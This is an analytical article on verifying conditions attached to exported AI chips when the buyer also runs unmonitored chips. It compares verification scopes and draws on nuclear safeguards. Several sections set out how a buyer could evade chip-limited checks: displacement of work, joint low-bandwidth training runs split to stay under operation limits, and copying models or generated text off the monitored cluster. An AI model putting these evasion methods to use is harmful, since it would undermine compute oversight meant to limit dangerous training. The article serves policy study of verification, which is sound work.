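# Verifying AI chips and cloud compute supplied by vendors when the buyer's other facilities are not monitored

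## Transferred chips, other chips, and the three scopes of verification

Exported AI chips often come with conditions. The vendor, or the vendor's government, may require that the chips stay in a named country, that certain companies never use them, or that nobody uses them for weapons work. Verification means finding out whether the buyer has kept to those conditions. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, defines it fairly strictly, as information that shows with a high degree of confidence whether someone has broken the export rules.

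*Transferred compute* is the chips, servers or cloud capacity that a vendor has supplied under checkable conditions ("compute" means computing capacity). Any other compute the buyer owns or rents is *untransferred compute*, which the conditions do not cover. Buyers usually have both, and most of the difficulty in verification arises because the two can be in the same building and do the same work.

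### From one chip to a data centre

An AI accelerator is a chip that does many simple multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the computation in training an AI model (adjusting its internal numbers against data) and in inference (running the finished model to get answers). Nvidia is the largest seller, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip sales, also tracks accelerators from Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. Other chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, from 2022. Its 2024 successor, the H200, has the same processing speed but more and faster memory.

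A server is one computer holding several accelerators, typically eight for the H100. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, goes mostly into racks, which are cabinets where 72 accelerators share very fast connections. A cluster is a set of servers or racks on a network fast enough for them to split a single job. A data centre is the building that houses this equipment, along with its power supply and cooling, and it may hold several clusters with different owners.

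Large AI work needs thousands of these chips because the biggest models don't fit in one chip's memory (80 gigabytes on an H100) and because a single chip would take too long. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes "large-scale" use to mean thousands of AI chips running for multiple months. A job that keeps 6,000 chips busy for three months would take a single chip 1,500 years. The chips also have to exchange intermediate results throughout the job, so they must be networked into a cluster. The need for so many chips is part of what makes verification conceivable, because a rule can cover users with thousands of chips and exempt a university group with eight.

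### Counting unlike chips

A buyer with three makes of accelerator needs a common unit, and so does anyone checking on it. US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the method, one takes the chip's peak speed for each number format it supports, multiplies by the number of bits in that format, and keeps the highest result. The speed has to be the one for "dense" calculations, in which the chip gets no credit for skipping zeros. With speed in trillions of operations per second:

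TPP = bits per number × peak speed in that format

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 8 × 1,979 = 15,832, or roughly 16,000. Reuters' *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, which draws on IFP's work, gives 15,840 for the equally fast H200, a difference due only to rounding.

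An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100. Huawei's best chip at the time of the Reuters comparison, the Ascend 910C, has a TPP of 12,032, or about 0.76 of an H100-equivalent. The total for a group of chips is the sum of their H100-equivalents. Under the US regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces, exporters likewise sum TPP chip by chip.

The H100-equivalent is a convenient but rough unit, and it is less accurate across chip generations. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, reaches 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers and 5,000 on 8-bit numbers. TPP multiplies speed by bit length and takes the larger result, 60,000, so it counts the GB300 as 3.8 H100s. A developer who trains in 8-bit gets the work of about 2.5. When IFP wrote in December 2025, most leading developers still trained in 8-bit or were only beginning to. For inference, TPP can instead understate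 a chip's performance. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but moves data in and out of memory about 40% faster, and Nvidia claims up to twice the H100's performance at running language models. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for inference hardware that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. Anyone who writes a limit in H100-equivalents should probably say which calculation they mean.

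### What counts as a transfer

The simplest transfer is a sale, in which a vendor in one country ships servers to a customer in another, who then owns them. What the customer does with them afterwards can also be a transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines re-export, for hardware, as shipping a controlled item from one foreign country to another. A reseller in Singapore who sends servers under US export controls on to Jakarta has re-exported them.

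BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines a transfer as "a change in end use or end user" within the same foreign country, so chips can be transferred without being moved. If a hospital group buys accelerators for medical imaging and a year later gives them to a missile designer in the same country, that is a transfer. It is also a transfer if the hospital group keeps the chips and starts using them to design missiles.

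Under a lease, the hardware sits in the customer's building while the lessor keeps the title. A cloud customer never has the hardware at all. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity there. BIS had long advised that a company selling such a service was not exporting anything, because it shipped the user no goods, software or technology. As CSET pointed out in 2023, Chinese companies barred from buying advanced chips for their foreign subsidiaries could therefore still rent the same chips from a cloud provider. An interim US rule of November 2026 requires a licence for part of that trade.

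Avellar uses "export" to cover sale abroad, re-export and in-country transfer. "Transfer" in its widest sense covers all three, plus leasing and cloud rental. The supplier's control over the compute differs with each form. A cloud provider can cut off a customer within hours, but a vendor that sold the servers outright two years ago may have little leverage beyond its contract and the option of withholding warranty service.

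### Where, who and what for

Avellar sorts the checks by what they are meant to establish. End-location verification checks where the hardware is, for example by sending an inspector to the data centre to find the servers. End-user verification checks who has the chips or can log in to them, which can involve a vendor searching company filings for a customer's real owners. End-use verification checks what the computing is for. If a customer says it will run weather forecasts, a first step is to see whether it works in weather forecasting.

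One answer is a poor substitute for the others. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey built on a database of such systems, cautions that a machine's location does not establish who uses it, since customers reach many of them remotely. The owner and the user can also differ. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* covers estimates of the compute that leading developers use, which Epoch distinguishes from the compute they own. And an approved user in an approved building can still run a job that the supplier forbade.

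Even a correct location check can go out of date, because chips can be moved afterwards. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a reported case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 accelerators through a Malaysian front company. The smuggler put them in a data centre in Malaysia so that inspectors would find them there, then sent them to China after the inspection.

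### One buyer, three scopes

Those questions do not specify which computers the checker may ask about. Suppose a hypothetical buyer has one known site with 16,000 H100-equivalents of capacity. A foreign vendor supplied 6,000 of them on the condition that the chips stay at the site, are used only by approved customers, and are not used for any restricted purpose. The other 10,000 came from earlier purchases and from other makers, and carry no such conditions. In TPP, the transferred chips total about 95 million and the others about 158 million, so the vendor's conditions cover 37.5% of the site's capacity.

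*Item-scoped verification* covers only the transferred compute. The inspector checks the serial numbers of the 6,000 transferred chips and asks who uses them and for what, but does not inspect the other racks.

*Facility-scoped verification* covers everything in a named data centre, whoever supplied it. The inspector accounts for all 16,000 H100-equivalents, including machines the vendor never sold and may know little about. Counting chips will not be enough, because H100-equivalents measure computing capacity. If the 10,000 untransferred H100-equivalents were all Ascend 910Cs, for example, there would be about 13,200 physical accelerators.

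*Buyer-wide verification* covers all of the company's or state's relevant compute. The inspector examines the 16,000 chips and any capacity the buyer rents elsewhere, and also searches for undeclared sites. The search is a different kind of task because the inspector has to show that no such sites exist.

The scopes match fairly well how Baker and colleagues break down verification of agreements between states. A verifier must show that the declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules, that the use of known data centres is fully accounted for, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Item-scoped checks do part of the first task for some of the chips, facility-scoped checks can do the second at one address, and only a buyer-wide check is meant to cover all three.

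How much the difference matters depends on how many chips are outside the scope. If this buyer had only a few dozen old accelerators besides its 6,000 transferred H100-equivalents, the vendor could learn nearly everything about the site from item-scoped verification. It can't when the buyer has 10,000 outside the scope. Those 10,000 already count as "thousands of AI chips" by Baker and colleagues' measure, enough for large-scale work without any transferred chips. The buyer can also use the 6,000 for *displacement* without breaking any condition on them, by moving permitted work onto them to free the other chips for restricted work.

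### Why the scope is often narrow

Even so, suppliers often don't insist on the wider scopes, and the first reason is leverage. A vendor or its government can refuse to ship the vendor's product or stop servicing it, but neither has comparable leverage over a Huawei server that the buyer already owns. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened a route for H200-class chips to reach China, is an example. Among other things, the exporter must certify that the recipient will screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and must list remote users tied to certain countries. Those duties concern access to the chips on the licence application.

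A supplier could still make the sale conditional on inspecting the rest of the building. Whether the buyer would agree depends on how much it wants the chips. A Chinese buyer might want them badly, since IFP put the H200's processing power about 32% above the 910C's and expected Chinese chip output in 2026 to reach only 1–2% of American output. The narrow scope is therefore partly a choice. But suppliers also worry about driving customers away. CNAS argued that requiring a licence for every shipment of AI chips above a given performance already encourages foreign firms to drop American companies from their supply chains, which reduces US leverage later. Demanding to inspect other vendors' machines would presumably add to that effect.

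Buyers have their own reasons to resist wider inspection. Baker and colleagues say verification must protect sensitive models, data and code, above all from theft, and they count exposure of this material among the ways verification could do harm. The more of a buyer's facilities an inspector sees, the more of this material could be exposed. A state buyer may also object on grounds of sovereignty. It may accept foreign conditions on foreign chips in order to get them, but regard the same inspector's interest in its domestic machines as an intrusion.

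Untransferred compute is also common. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock, across five chip makers, at more than 15 million H100-equivalents as of January 2026. The invented buyer's whole site is about 0.1 per cent of that. Some of the stock has never depended on an American accelerator vendor. For example, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on its own Ascend chips. Some of the stock predates the current rules. CSET expected in 2023 that Chinese companies would fall back on stockpiles of earlier imports, and since Epoch puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, an accelerator bought that year could be working until 2029.

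The cost of checking also gives BIS a reason to start with the chips it licensed. According to Avellar, BIS was struggling as of July 2026 to carry out even its existing verification, with a relatively small budget and outdated technology. The administration had requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar thinks would not close the gap.

Some analysts doubt that even this much is achievable everywhere. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that nobody can feasibly control who ends up using H200s sold to China, or for what, and that the sales will therefore help prohibited military users. Avellar, writing for IAPS about exports in general, argues that a mechanism people can evade is still worth having if it makes evasion expensive enough. The two positions are compatible, because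 a check may make cheating more expensive for a shell company in a third country but do very little against a large state that is willing to pay.

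## Deciding what a check limited to transferred chips has to prove

After a year of inspecting the invented buyer's 6,000 transferred chips and finding nothing wrong, the vendor might want to claim one of three things:

- Nobody misused these chips.
- The transfer did not help a restricted activity, such as training a model to design missiles.
- The buyer did not carry out that activity.

The claim about the buyer is by far the strongest. If the buyer never trained a missile model on any machine, then it never trained one on the transferred chips, and the transfer didn't help it train one. The reverse doesn't hold, because a buyer can keep the 6,000 chips busy with weather forecasts while it trains the missile model on the other 10,000. Whether the transfer helped is harder to settle than either of the other claims, because it depends on what the buyer would have done without the chips. A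 buyer with enough spare capacity of its own might have trained the same model anyway.

If item-scoped verification worked perfectly, the inspector would always know where each transferred chip is, who is using it and what it is computing. Assuming this is generous, since Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies for checking what chips do still need to be built or stress-tested. They also point out that proving a model stayed under a limit on operations doesn't settle whether the limit addresses the danger people are worried about. Similarly, perfect checks would support the claim that nobody misused the transferred chips, but the buyer could still use them to help its unmonitored facilities by moving work between machines, running one job across both sets of chips, or copying what the transferred chips produce.

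### Displacement

Let T be the transferred capacity, U the untransferred capacity, and L the permitted work that the buyer already runs on its untransferred chips, all in H100-equivalents. L can't be larger than U, because the work fits there today. Before the transfer, the buyer has U − L left over for restricted work. When the new chips arrive, it moves as much permitted work onto them as will fit, which is either all of L or as much as T can hold:

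capacity freed for restricted work = min(L, T)

If U = 10,000, T = 6,000 and L = 8,000, the buyer starts with 2,000 H100-equivalents to spare. It moves 6,000 of its permitted work onto the transferred chips and leaves 2,000 where it was, so it now has 8,000 for restricted work, four times as much. If L is only 3,000, all of the permitted work moves to the transferred chips, and the spare capacity rises from 7,000 to 10,000. The other half of the transferred chips stand idle or take on new permitted work.

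| Permitted work (L) | Available for restricted work before the transfer | After the transfer, with perfect checks | After the transfer, with no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 | 13,000 |

The last column is U + T − L because, without checks, the buyer can put any job on any chip. If the permitted work needs 8,000 chips, perfect checks don't reduce the capacity available for the missile model, but if it needs 3,000, they reduce that capacity by 3,000 chips. The checks therefore have the least effect on buyers with plenty of permitted work, though vendors would probably feel safer selling to them. Foreign aid raises the same problem, since money given for a hospital can free a government's own money for its army.

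The formula assumes that L is fixed, meaning the buyer does the same permitted work with or without the transfer. In practice, buyers tend to find new work for cheap new capacity. The weather service may run finer forecasts, or more of them. If new permitted work takes up N of the transferred chips, only T − N can take over old work, and the transfer frees min(L, T − N). With L = 8,000 and N = 4,000, it frees 2,000 chips instead of 6,000. If the buyer orders 6,000 chips for a new service that uses all of them, the transfer frees none.

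This could make displacement a small problem for some buyers. But the inspector can't tell which ones, because a forecast run on a transferred chip looks the same whether the work is new or used to run on the buyer's other chips. To tell the difference, the inspector would have to know what those other chips were doing before the transfer and what they are doing now, and the check doesn't cover them.

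L should also be limited to work the buyer can move. If the vendor's conditions allow only approved customers, jobs for anyone else have to stay where they are. Software written for one maker's chips may also need rewriting before it runs on another's.

The freed chips may also be poorly suited to the restricted work. *MindVL* (2025), a paper on training models with Huawei's Ascend chips, lists their drawbacks compared with Nvidia's. The Ascend cards it describes have 64 gigabytes of memory, which risks interrupting the training of very large models, and they exchange data over slower connections. Most training software is written for Nvidia chips, and adapting it is costly and reduces performance. If an untransferred H100-equivalent does only 60% as much missile-model training as a real H100, the 6,000 freed can do as much of it as 3,600 real H100s. If they can't do that training at all,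 displacement doesn't help the buyer. That seems unlikely for Ascend chips, since the purpose of the *MindVL* work was to train models on them efficiently.

### Joint runs

The buyer can also use both sets of chips for a single training run, which matters if a rule limits how large a run may be. Say the limit is 10^26 operations, and each H100-equivalent does 4×10^14 useful operations a second. That is about a fifth of the H100's peak 8-bit speed. Over 200 days, or 17.28 million seconds, the totals are:

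- transferred chips: 6,000 × 4×10^14 × 1.728×10^7 ≈ 4.1×10^25
- untransferred chips: 10,000 × 4×10^14 × 1.728×10^7 ≈ 6.9×10^25
- both together: about 1.1×10^26

Each part is under the limit, but the total exceeds it. An inspector who counts every operation on the transferred chips will correctly report 4.1×10^25. The inspector may notice data arriving from machines outside the cluster, but can't count the operations behind that data without access to those machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the problem to "structuring" in finance, where someone splits up a large sum so that no single payment is big enough to report. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, raise a similar concern, that groups of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor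 even fairly small data centres.

How well the two parts work together depends on the link between them. The hypothetical buyer has both sets of chips at one site, so it can connect them at normal data-centre speeds unless the vendor's conditions forbid it. The link becomes a problem if the conditions require separate networks, or if the untransferred chips are in another city.

In the usual method, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and works through part of a batch of data. It then calculates a gradient, which contains one number for each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers) and indicates how to change them. The groups combine their gradients, make the same change to every copy, and go on to the next batch. The data they exchange at each update therefore grows with the size of the model.

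Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek v3 over an internet connection. That model has 671 billion parameters and needed about 235,000 updates. At 32 bits per parameter, each update moves about 43 trillion bits, counting both sending and receiving. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, one update takes about eight days and the whole run takes 5,000 years. On the same assumptions, an update over a business line of 10 gigabits a second (Gbps) would take 72 minutes and the run would take 32 years. To finish in 200 days, the buyer would have to complete an update every 74 seconds, which requires roughly 580 Gbps.

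A rich buyer can pay for a link like that. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* presents a design for a single training run across 23 sites joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. It estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and that training would take at most 5% longer. It also reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and that Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

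Long links between data centres do cause congestion problems. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026), which has several co-authors at Nvidia, describes how the network drops data when traffic from a distant site collides with local traffic on arrival. News of the congestion reaches the sending site too late for it to slow down. In the paper's tests, storing the overflow at the receiving end until the congestion cleared cut the time per training step by up to 14%. The paper also treats training across several data centres as already normal for runs on tens of thousands of chips.

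The cheaper option is to send less data. In a method called DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), each group of chips trains alone for many steps and exchanges only the accumulated change to the model. At 500 steps per exchange, the 580 Gbps in the example falls to about 1.2 Gbps, which an ordinary business line can carry. According to Epoch AI, the original DiLoCo experiments found only a small loss of quality at that setting. The loss grows with the number of groups, and going from one group to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each doubling of the number of groups reduces effective compute by about the same proportion, two groups lose around 13%. The buyer's joint run would then be equivalent to about 9.7×10^25 operations of ordinary training, about 40% more than the 6.9×10^25 that the untransferred chips could perform alone.

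Tests in 2026 partly confirmed that this works over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary training. The models did about equally well on benchmarks, averaging 64.1% against 64.4%.

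*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also reports an experiment in which extra chips joined a training run partway through and later left. Using sixteen groups of chips instead of four for half of the computation shortened the run by 38%, with no clear loss of quality. So the transferred chips could contribute to a joint run without being part of it from beginning to end.

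Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model over far worse links, using the ordinary internet to connect up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The participants alternated between computing for 20 minutes and exchanging heavily compressed updates for about 70 seconds, which kept the chips working about 94.5% of the time. The model performed roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text. macrocosmosai, in *Orion-100B*, has since announced distributed training at the hundred-billion-parameter scale, but this is the company's own unreviewed account.

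These training runs are all small compared with the example. Covenant-72B took about 4.8×10^23 operations, roughly 1/200 of the limit, on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* shows the method matching ordinary training only up to 9 billion parameters. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-based runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the time, and thought such runs were unlikely to catch up this decade.

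But Epoch mainly doubted that scattered volunteers could gather enough chips, and was fairly optimistic about the links. The invented buyer already has its chips and could build proper links between them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a run across their own clusters from communities that pool computers over the internet. The buyer is much closer to the large companies, so the modest size of the internet runs is only weak evidence that the buyer would fail.

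Combining chips from different makers in one job is another obstacle. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 98% of the throughput of an all-Nvidia system, with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. But *HetCCL* (2026) reports that adding two servers from another maker to two Nvidia servers raised training throughput by only 56%, where a perfect combination of equally fast servers would have raised it by 100%.

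The untransferred chips alone would take 289 days to reach 10^26 operations. Adding the 6,000 transferred chips would shorten the run to 181 days if there were no losses. If the buyer lost as much as in the *HetCCL* test, the transferred chips would add only 56% of their capacity, and the joint run would take about 217 days. Poor links and mixed hardware therefore seem mostly to slow the buyer down, and a limit on operations doesn't restrict how long a run takes.

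The vendor can make joint runs harder without inspecting the buyer's other chips. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips, and this limit would apply only to the transferred cluster. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another, but their outside link is fast enough only for the text a model reads and writes, and too slow for training gradients. The limit would have to be very tight, since Google's simulation needed only 0.84 Gbps. It would not address displacement, which requires no data to pass between the transferred chips and the others.

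Other remedies go beyond checking the transferred chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests capping the memory or size of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for the traffic patterns of distributed training, or relying on intelligence agencies. It warns that a competent adversary might be able to hide the traffic.

### Copying the results

A trained model is a file, so the buyer can train one on the transferred chips, then copy it to the untransferred chips and use it there for work that the conditions forbid. Copying is far easier than joint training because the data has to cross only once. A 671-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up about 1.3 terabytes. The 10 Gbps line that would need 32 years for a conventional joint run could transfer it in 18 minutes. The buyer could also move it on a hard drive.

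The vendor permits training general-purpose models, so the buyer could train one on the transferred chips and then adapt it to missile design on its own chips. Adapting a model usually takes much less compute than training one from scratch. Lidin and colleagues turned Covenant-72B into a chat assistant with about 14.8 billion tokens of further training, a little over 1% of the 1.1 trillion used in the original run. A missile model might well need more than that, but the buyer has 10,000 H100-equivalents to adapt it with. The inspector would see an ordinary training run on the transferred chips and correctly conclude that nobody had misused them.

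Text that a model generates can be just as useful as the model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts can take most of the compute, and it is easy to spread across machines with slow connections because they send back mainly text. Epoch AI describes a 2025 run, INTELLECT-2, that used more than 800 scattered machines and spent four times as much compute on generating attempts as on training. A buyer could have its transferred chips generate the attempts and its untransferred chips train the model on them, so the transferred chips would never train anything. Scher and Thiergart's limit on outgoing data wouldn't help much, because they designed it to let text through.

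To prevent models from being copied, Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's parameters inside the data centre, and monitoring that data centre closely. For the hypothetical buyer, this security would have to surround the transferred cluster itself, because the chips that might receive a copy are in the same building. A contract can also forbid the buyer to use the model or its text for certain purposes elsewhere, but once the model or text has left the cluster, checks limited to the transferred chips can't show whether the buyer is complying.

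### Which goals the item scope can serve

To decide whether checking only the transferred chips is enough, a supplier can ask whether someone could defeat the goal while every one of those chips stays in its rack and does only permitted work. If so, checks on those chips are not enough, however good they are.

A check limited to the 6,000 transferred chips can in principle detect smuggling, whatever the buyer does with its other 10,000. A smuggled chip has left its rack, which breaks a condition on that chip. Checks can fail in practice, as in the reported Malaysian case, but the remedy is to check the same chips better or more often.

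If the supplier wants to stop a named user, such as a missile institute, from owning or logging in to the transferred chips, a check limited to those chips is enough, for the same reason as with smuggling. It isn't enough if the supplier wants to keep the institute short of computing power. A buyer with 8,000 H100-equivalents of permitted work could move work onto the transferred chips, which would free 6,000 H100-equivalents elsewhere to rent to the institute. It could also train a model on the transferred chips and hand that over. The freed capacity would be of little use if the institute needs something only the transferred chips can do, but the buyer could still give the institute the model.

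A cap on the buyer's total training fails the test, because the buyer could exceed it using untransferred chips alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement has to be under control. It divides the work into keeping monitored facilities compliant, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. A perfect check limited to transferred chips does only the first task, and only for 6,000 chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller, who argues that controlling AI compute would mean controlling all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best.

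The supplier may not need to control everything, however. Scher and Thiergart measure the burden of proof in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) and ask whether enough unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. In the example, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. The 10,000 untransferred H100-equivalents supply 48 million in 200 days, which is too few to break the cap, but they could break it alone in 289 days. If the inspector can rule out any contribution from the transferred chips, this delays a violation by 108 days compared with a joint run without losses. The supplier can rely on that delay only if it knows that the untransferred total is 10,000, which it would have to learn from checks that go beyond the transferred chips. For a buyer with 48 untransferred H100-equivalents, the same calculation gives 165 years, so checking the transferred chips would be enough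 to enforce the cap.

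## Writing the scope into a contract, licence or treaty

The drafter of the conditions on the hypothetical buyer's 6,000 transferred chips has to decide what each condition applies to, because an inspector can check only what the text entitles them to see.

### What an obligation can attach to

The table assumes that the transferred chips are 6,000 actual H100s, eight to a server.

| Attached to | What the buyer discloses | What it costs the buyer | What escapes |
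|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Serial number and place of 6,000 accelerators | A record of every repair and move | What each chip computes |
| Server | 750 serial numbers | Less paperwork, but no free swapping of parts | Chips that leave a server that stays put |
| Cluster | Network layout and outside links | Permission to rewire or expand | Copies of models and text that leave the cluster |
| Building | Every machine on the site, whoever sold it | Exposure of other vendors' and tenants' equipment | Other sites and rented capacity |
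| Customer | Names, owners and log-in records | Screening work and some customers' trust | Forbidden work by an approved customer |
| Use | Job descriptions, logs, perhaps details of the model | Trade secrets and delays | The same job on a machine outside the scope |

Most contracts would need several of these because they cover different problems. A rule about smuggling should apply to the chip, while a rule about a missile institute should apply to the customer.

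Terms about use are the hardest to word. "Military purposes" is vague, so drafters may prefer a numerical threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set number of operations. The proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. At the speed assumed for the joint training run, the 6,000 transferred chips would reach the lowest threshold in about seven minutes and the highest in about 48 days.

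Any such limit also goes out of date, because better algorithms need fewer operations to produce the same model. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal to review the limit yearly and another to review it every couple of months, which is much more often than most people renegotiate a hardware contract. The parties would also have to say whether adapting a trained model counts towards the limit, since researchers disagree about that.

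A buyer's promise can cover more machines than inspectors are allowed to check. For example, the buyer could promise to do no missile work on any machine it owns, but let inspectors see only the 6,000 transferred chips. The promise would still be useful for the other 10,000 chips, even though nobody would be verifying it there. If a defector or a published paper later revealed missile work on them, the vendor could treat it as a breach and stop deliveries. If the promise covered only the transferred chips, that work would not be a breach.

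### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear suppliers have faced this choice since the 1950s. Plutonium and enriched uranium can go into a reactor or a bomb, and some countries that bought foreign reactors also had nuclear plants of their own. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs inspections, called safeguards, to detect whether anyone diverts civilian material to weapons.

The IAEA's older, item-based agreements follow *The Agency's Safeguards System* (INFCIRC/66, 1968). Under these rules, the IAEA inspects an item if it came from an IAEA project, if it came from a deal with another state in which the parties asked for inspections, or if the country volunteered it. If a country builds its own reactor and runs it on its own uranium, INFCIRC/66 covers the reactor or the uranium only if the country volunteers it.

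Safeguards on a supplied item extend to what the item makes. Plutonium produced in a foreign-supplied reactor comes under safeguards even when the fuel was mined at home. If the reactor is home-built and only some of the fuel is under safeguards, then under IAEA rules the amount of plutonium covered depends on that fuel's share of the fissionable isotopes (the atoms that can sustain a chain reaction) in the reactor. All the new plutonium comes under safeguards if that share is 30% or more, but only a fifth of it does if the share is 20%.

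Mixing is common in reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel. The plant is supposed to measure safeguarded material separately where it can. Otherwise, inspectors cover everything the plant processes in that "campaign", the period between two wash-outs of the equipment. The state and the IAEA then agree on which part of the output stays under safeguards.

A state can also free a batch of material from safeguards by placing a substitute under them. The substitute must be the same element and contain at least as great a weight of fissionable isotopes, at a similar or higher concentration. The obligation therefore applies to a quantity and quality of material rather than to particular atoms. It ends when the material is returned to the original supplier under certain conditions, or when the IAEA finds that it has been used up, diluted beyond use or become practically irrecoverable.

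The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 introduced a wider kind of agreement, in which countries without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The treaty's wording, repeated in Iran's agreement with the IAEA, applies the procedures to material inside or outside any principal nuclear facility. Safeguards apply regardless of origin, so they also cover a domestically built reactor that uses domestically mined uranium.

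Suppliers could still sell to countries outside the treaty on item-based terms. The NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026) reprints the conditions of the Zangger Committee, a group of supplier states that interprets the treaty's export rule. The buyer may not divert nuclear material from the supplied plant to weapons, must accept safeguards on the supplied items and that material, and may not re-export either unless the recipient accepts safeguards. The committee discussed adding full coverage as a condition, according to a United Nations (2005) document, but its working paper of March 2026 lists only the original conditions.

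The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a separate body, went further. It began after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. According to the group's *Why was the NSG created?*, the explosion demonstrated that a country could misuse technology transferred for peaceful purposes. Members agreed on guidelines in 1977 but could not agree to demand safeguards on everything a buyer had.

Strulak (1993), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, blames mainly commercial interest. He chaired the group in 1992, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. Some suppliers adopted the wider demand on their own, starting with Canada in 1976. The United States followed in 1978, but Germany waited until 1990. The group didn't meet for more than 13 years. According to Strulak, the end of the Cold War improved relations among the members, and the Gulf War revealed how many of their exports had ended up in Iraq's weapons programme.

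In April 1992 the 27 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed not to supply listed nuclear items to a country without nuclear weapons unless it had accepted safeguards on all the material in its current and future peaceful activities. The rule, which the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992) reproduces, exempted existing contracts and items essential to the safety of existing plants. In its announcement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) cited the need to keep commercial competition from compromising the members' shared aims. Because all members adopted the same rule, a buyer that refused wide safeguards could no longer get easier terms from another member.

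India later obtained a different arrangement. In *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), India's Ministry of External Affairs published a plan to separate civilian from military facilities, a division it described as "solely an Indian determination". India offered to place under safeguards 14 of its 22 thermal power reactors in operation or under construction, which would raise the covered share of thermal capacity from 19% to 65% by 2014. It excluded its fast breeder reactors and any facility in a "larger hub of strategic significance", even one that did no strategic work itself. *India's Nuclear Separation Plan*, a research report for the US Congress, called full civil nuclear cooperation with India at odds with nearly three decades of American policy.

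The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) put this division into legal form. It covers facilities that India chooses to list, items supplied under safeguards, and the nuclear material that either produces. It also covers any other place in India while that place holds safeguarded items. One clause limits the agreement to this scope, and the list of facilities was still blank when the IAEA published the text. India could keep running its breeder reactors outside the agreement. Displacement was presumably possible too, since importing fuel for the listed reactors could leave more Indian uranium for unlisted facilities.

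### How far the comparison carries over to computing

A chip is more like a reactor than like its fuel, since it lasts for years and makes something else. Inspectors have trouble establishing what a chip has made, whereas the IAEA can weigh uranium, test its enrichment and express the result in "effective kilograms". For uranium enriched to at least 1%, that is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A hundred kilograms at 20% count as 4 effective kilograms, and the same weight at 90% counts as 81. If the records list more uranium than inspectors measure, they have evidence that some is missing.

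Computation leaves no comparable physical trace. A chip that spent June on missile simulations looks the same in July as one that spent June on weather forecasts. Logs could show the difference, but someone has to record them at the time and protect them from tampering.

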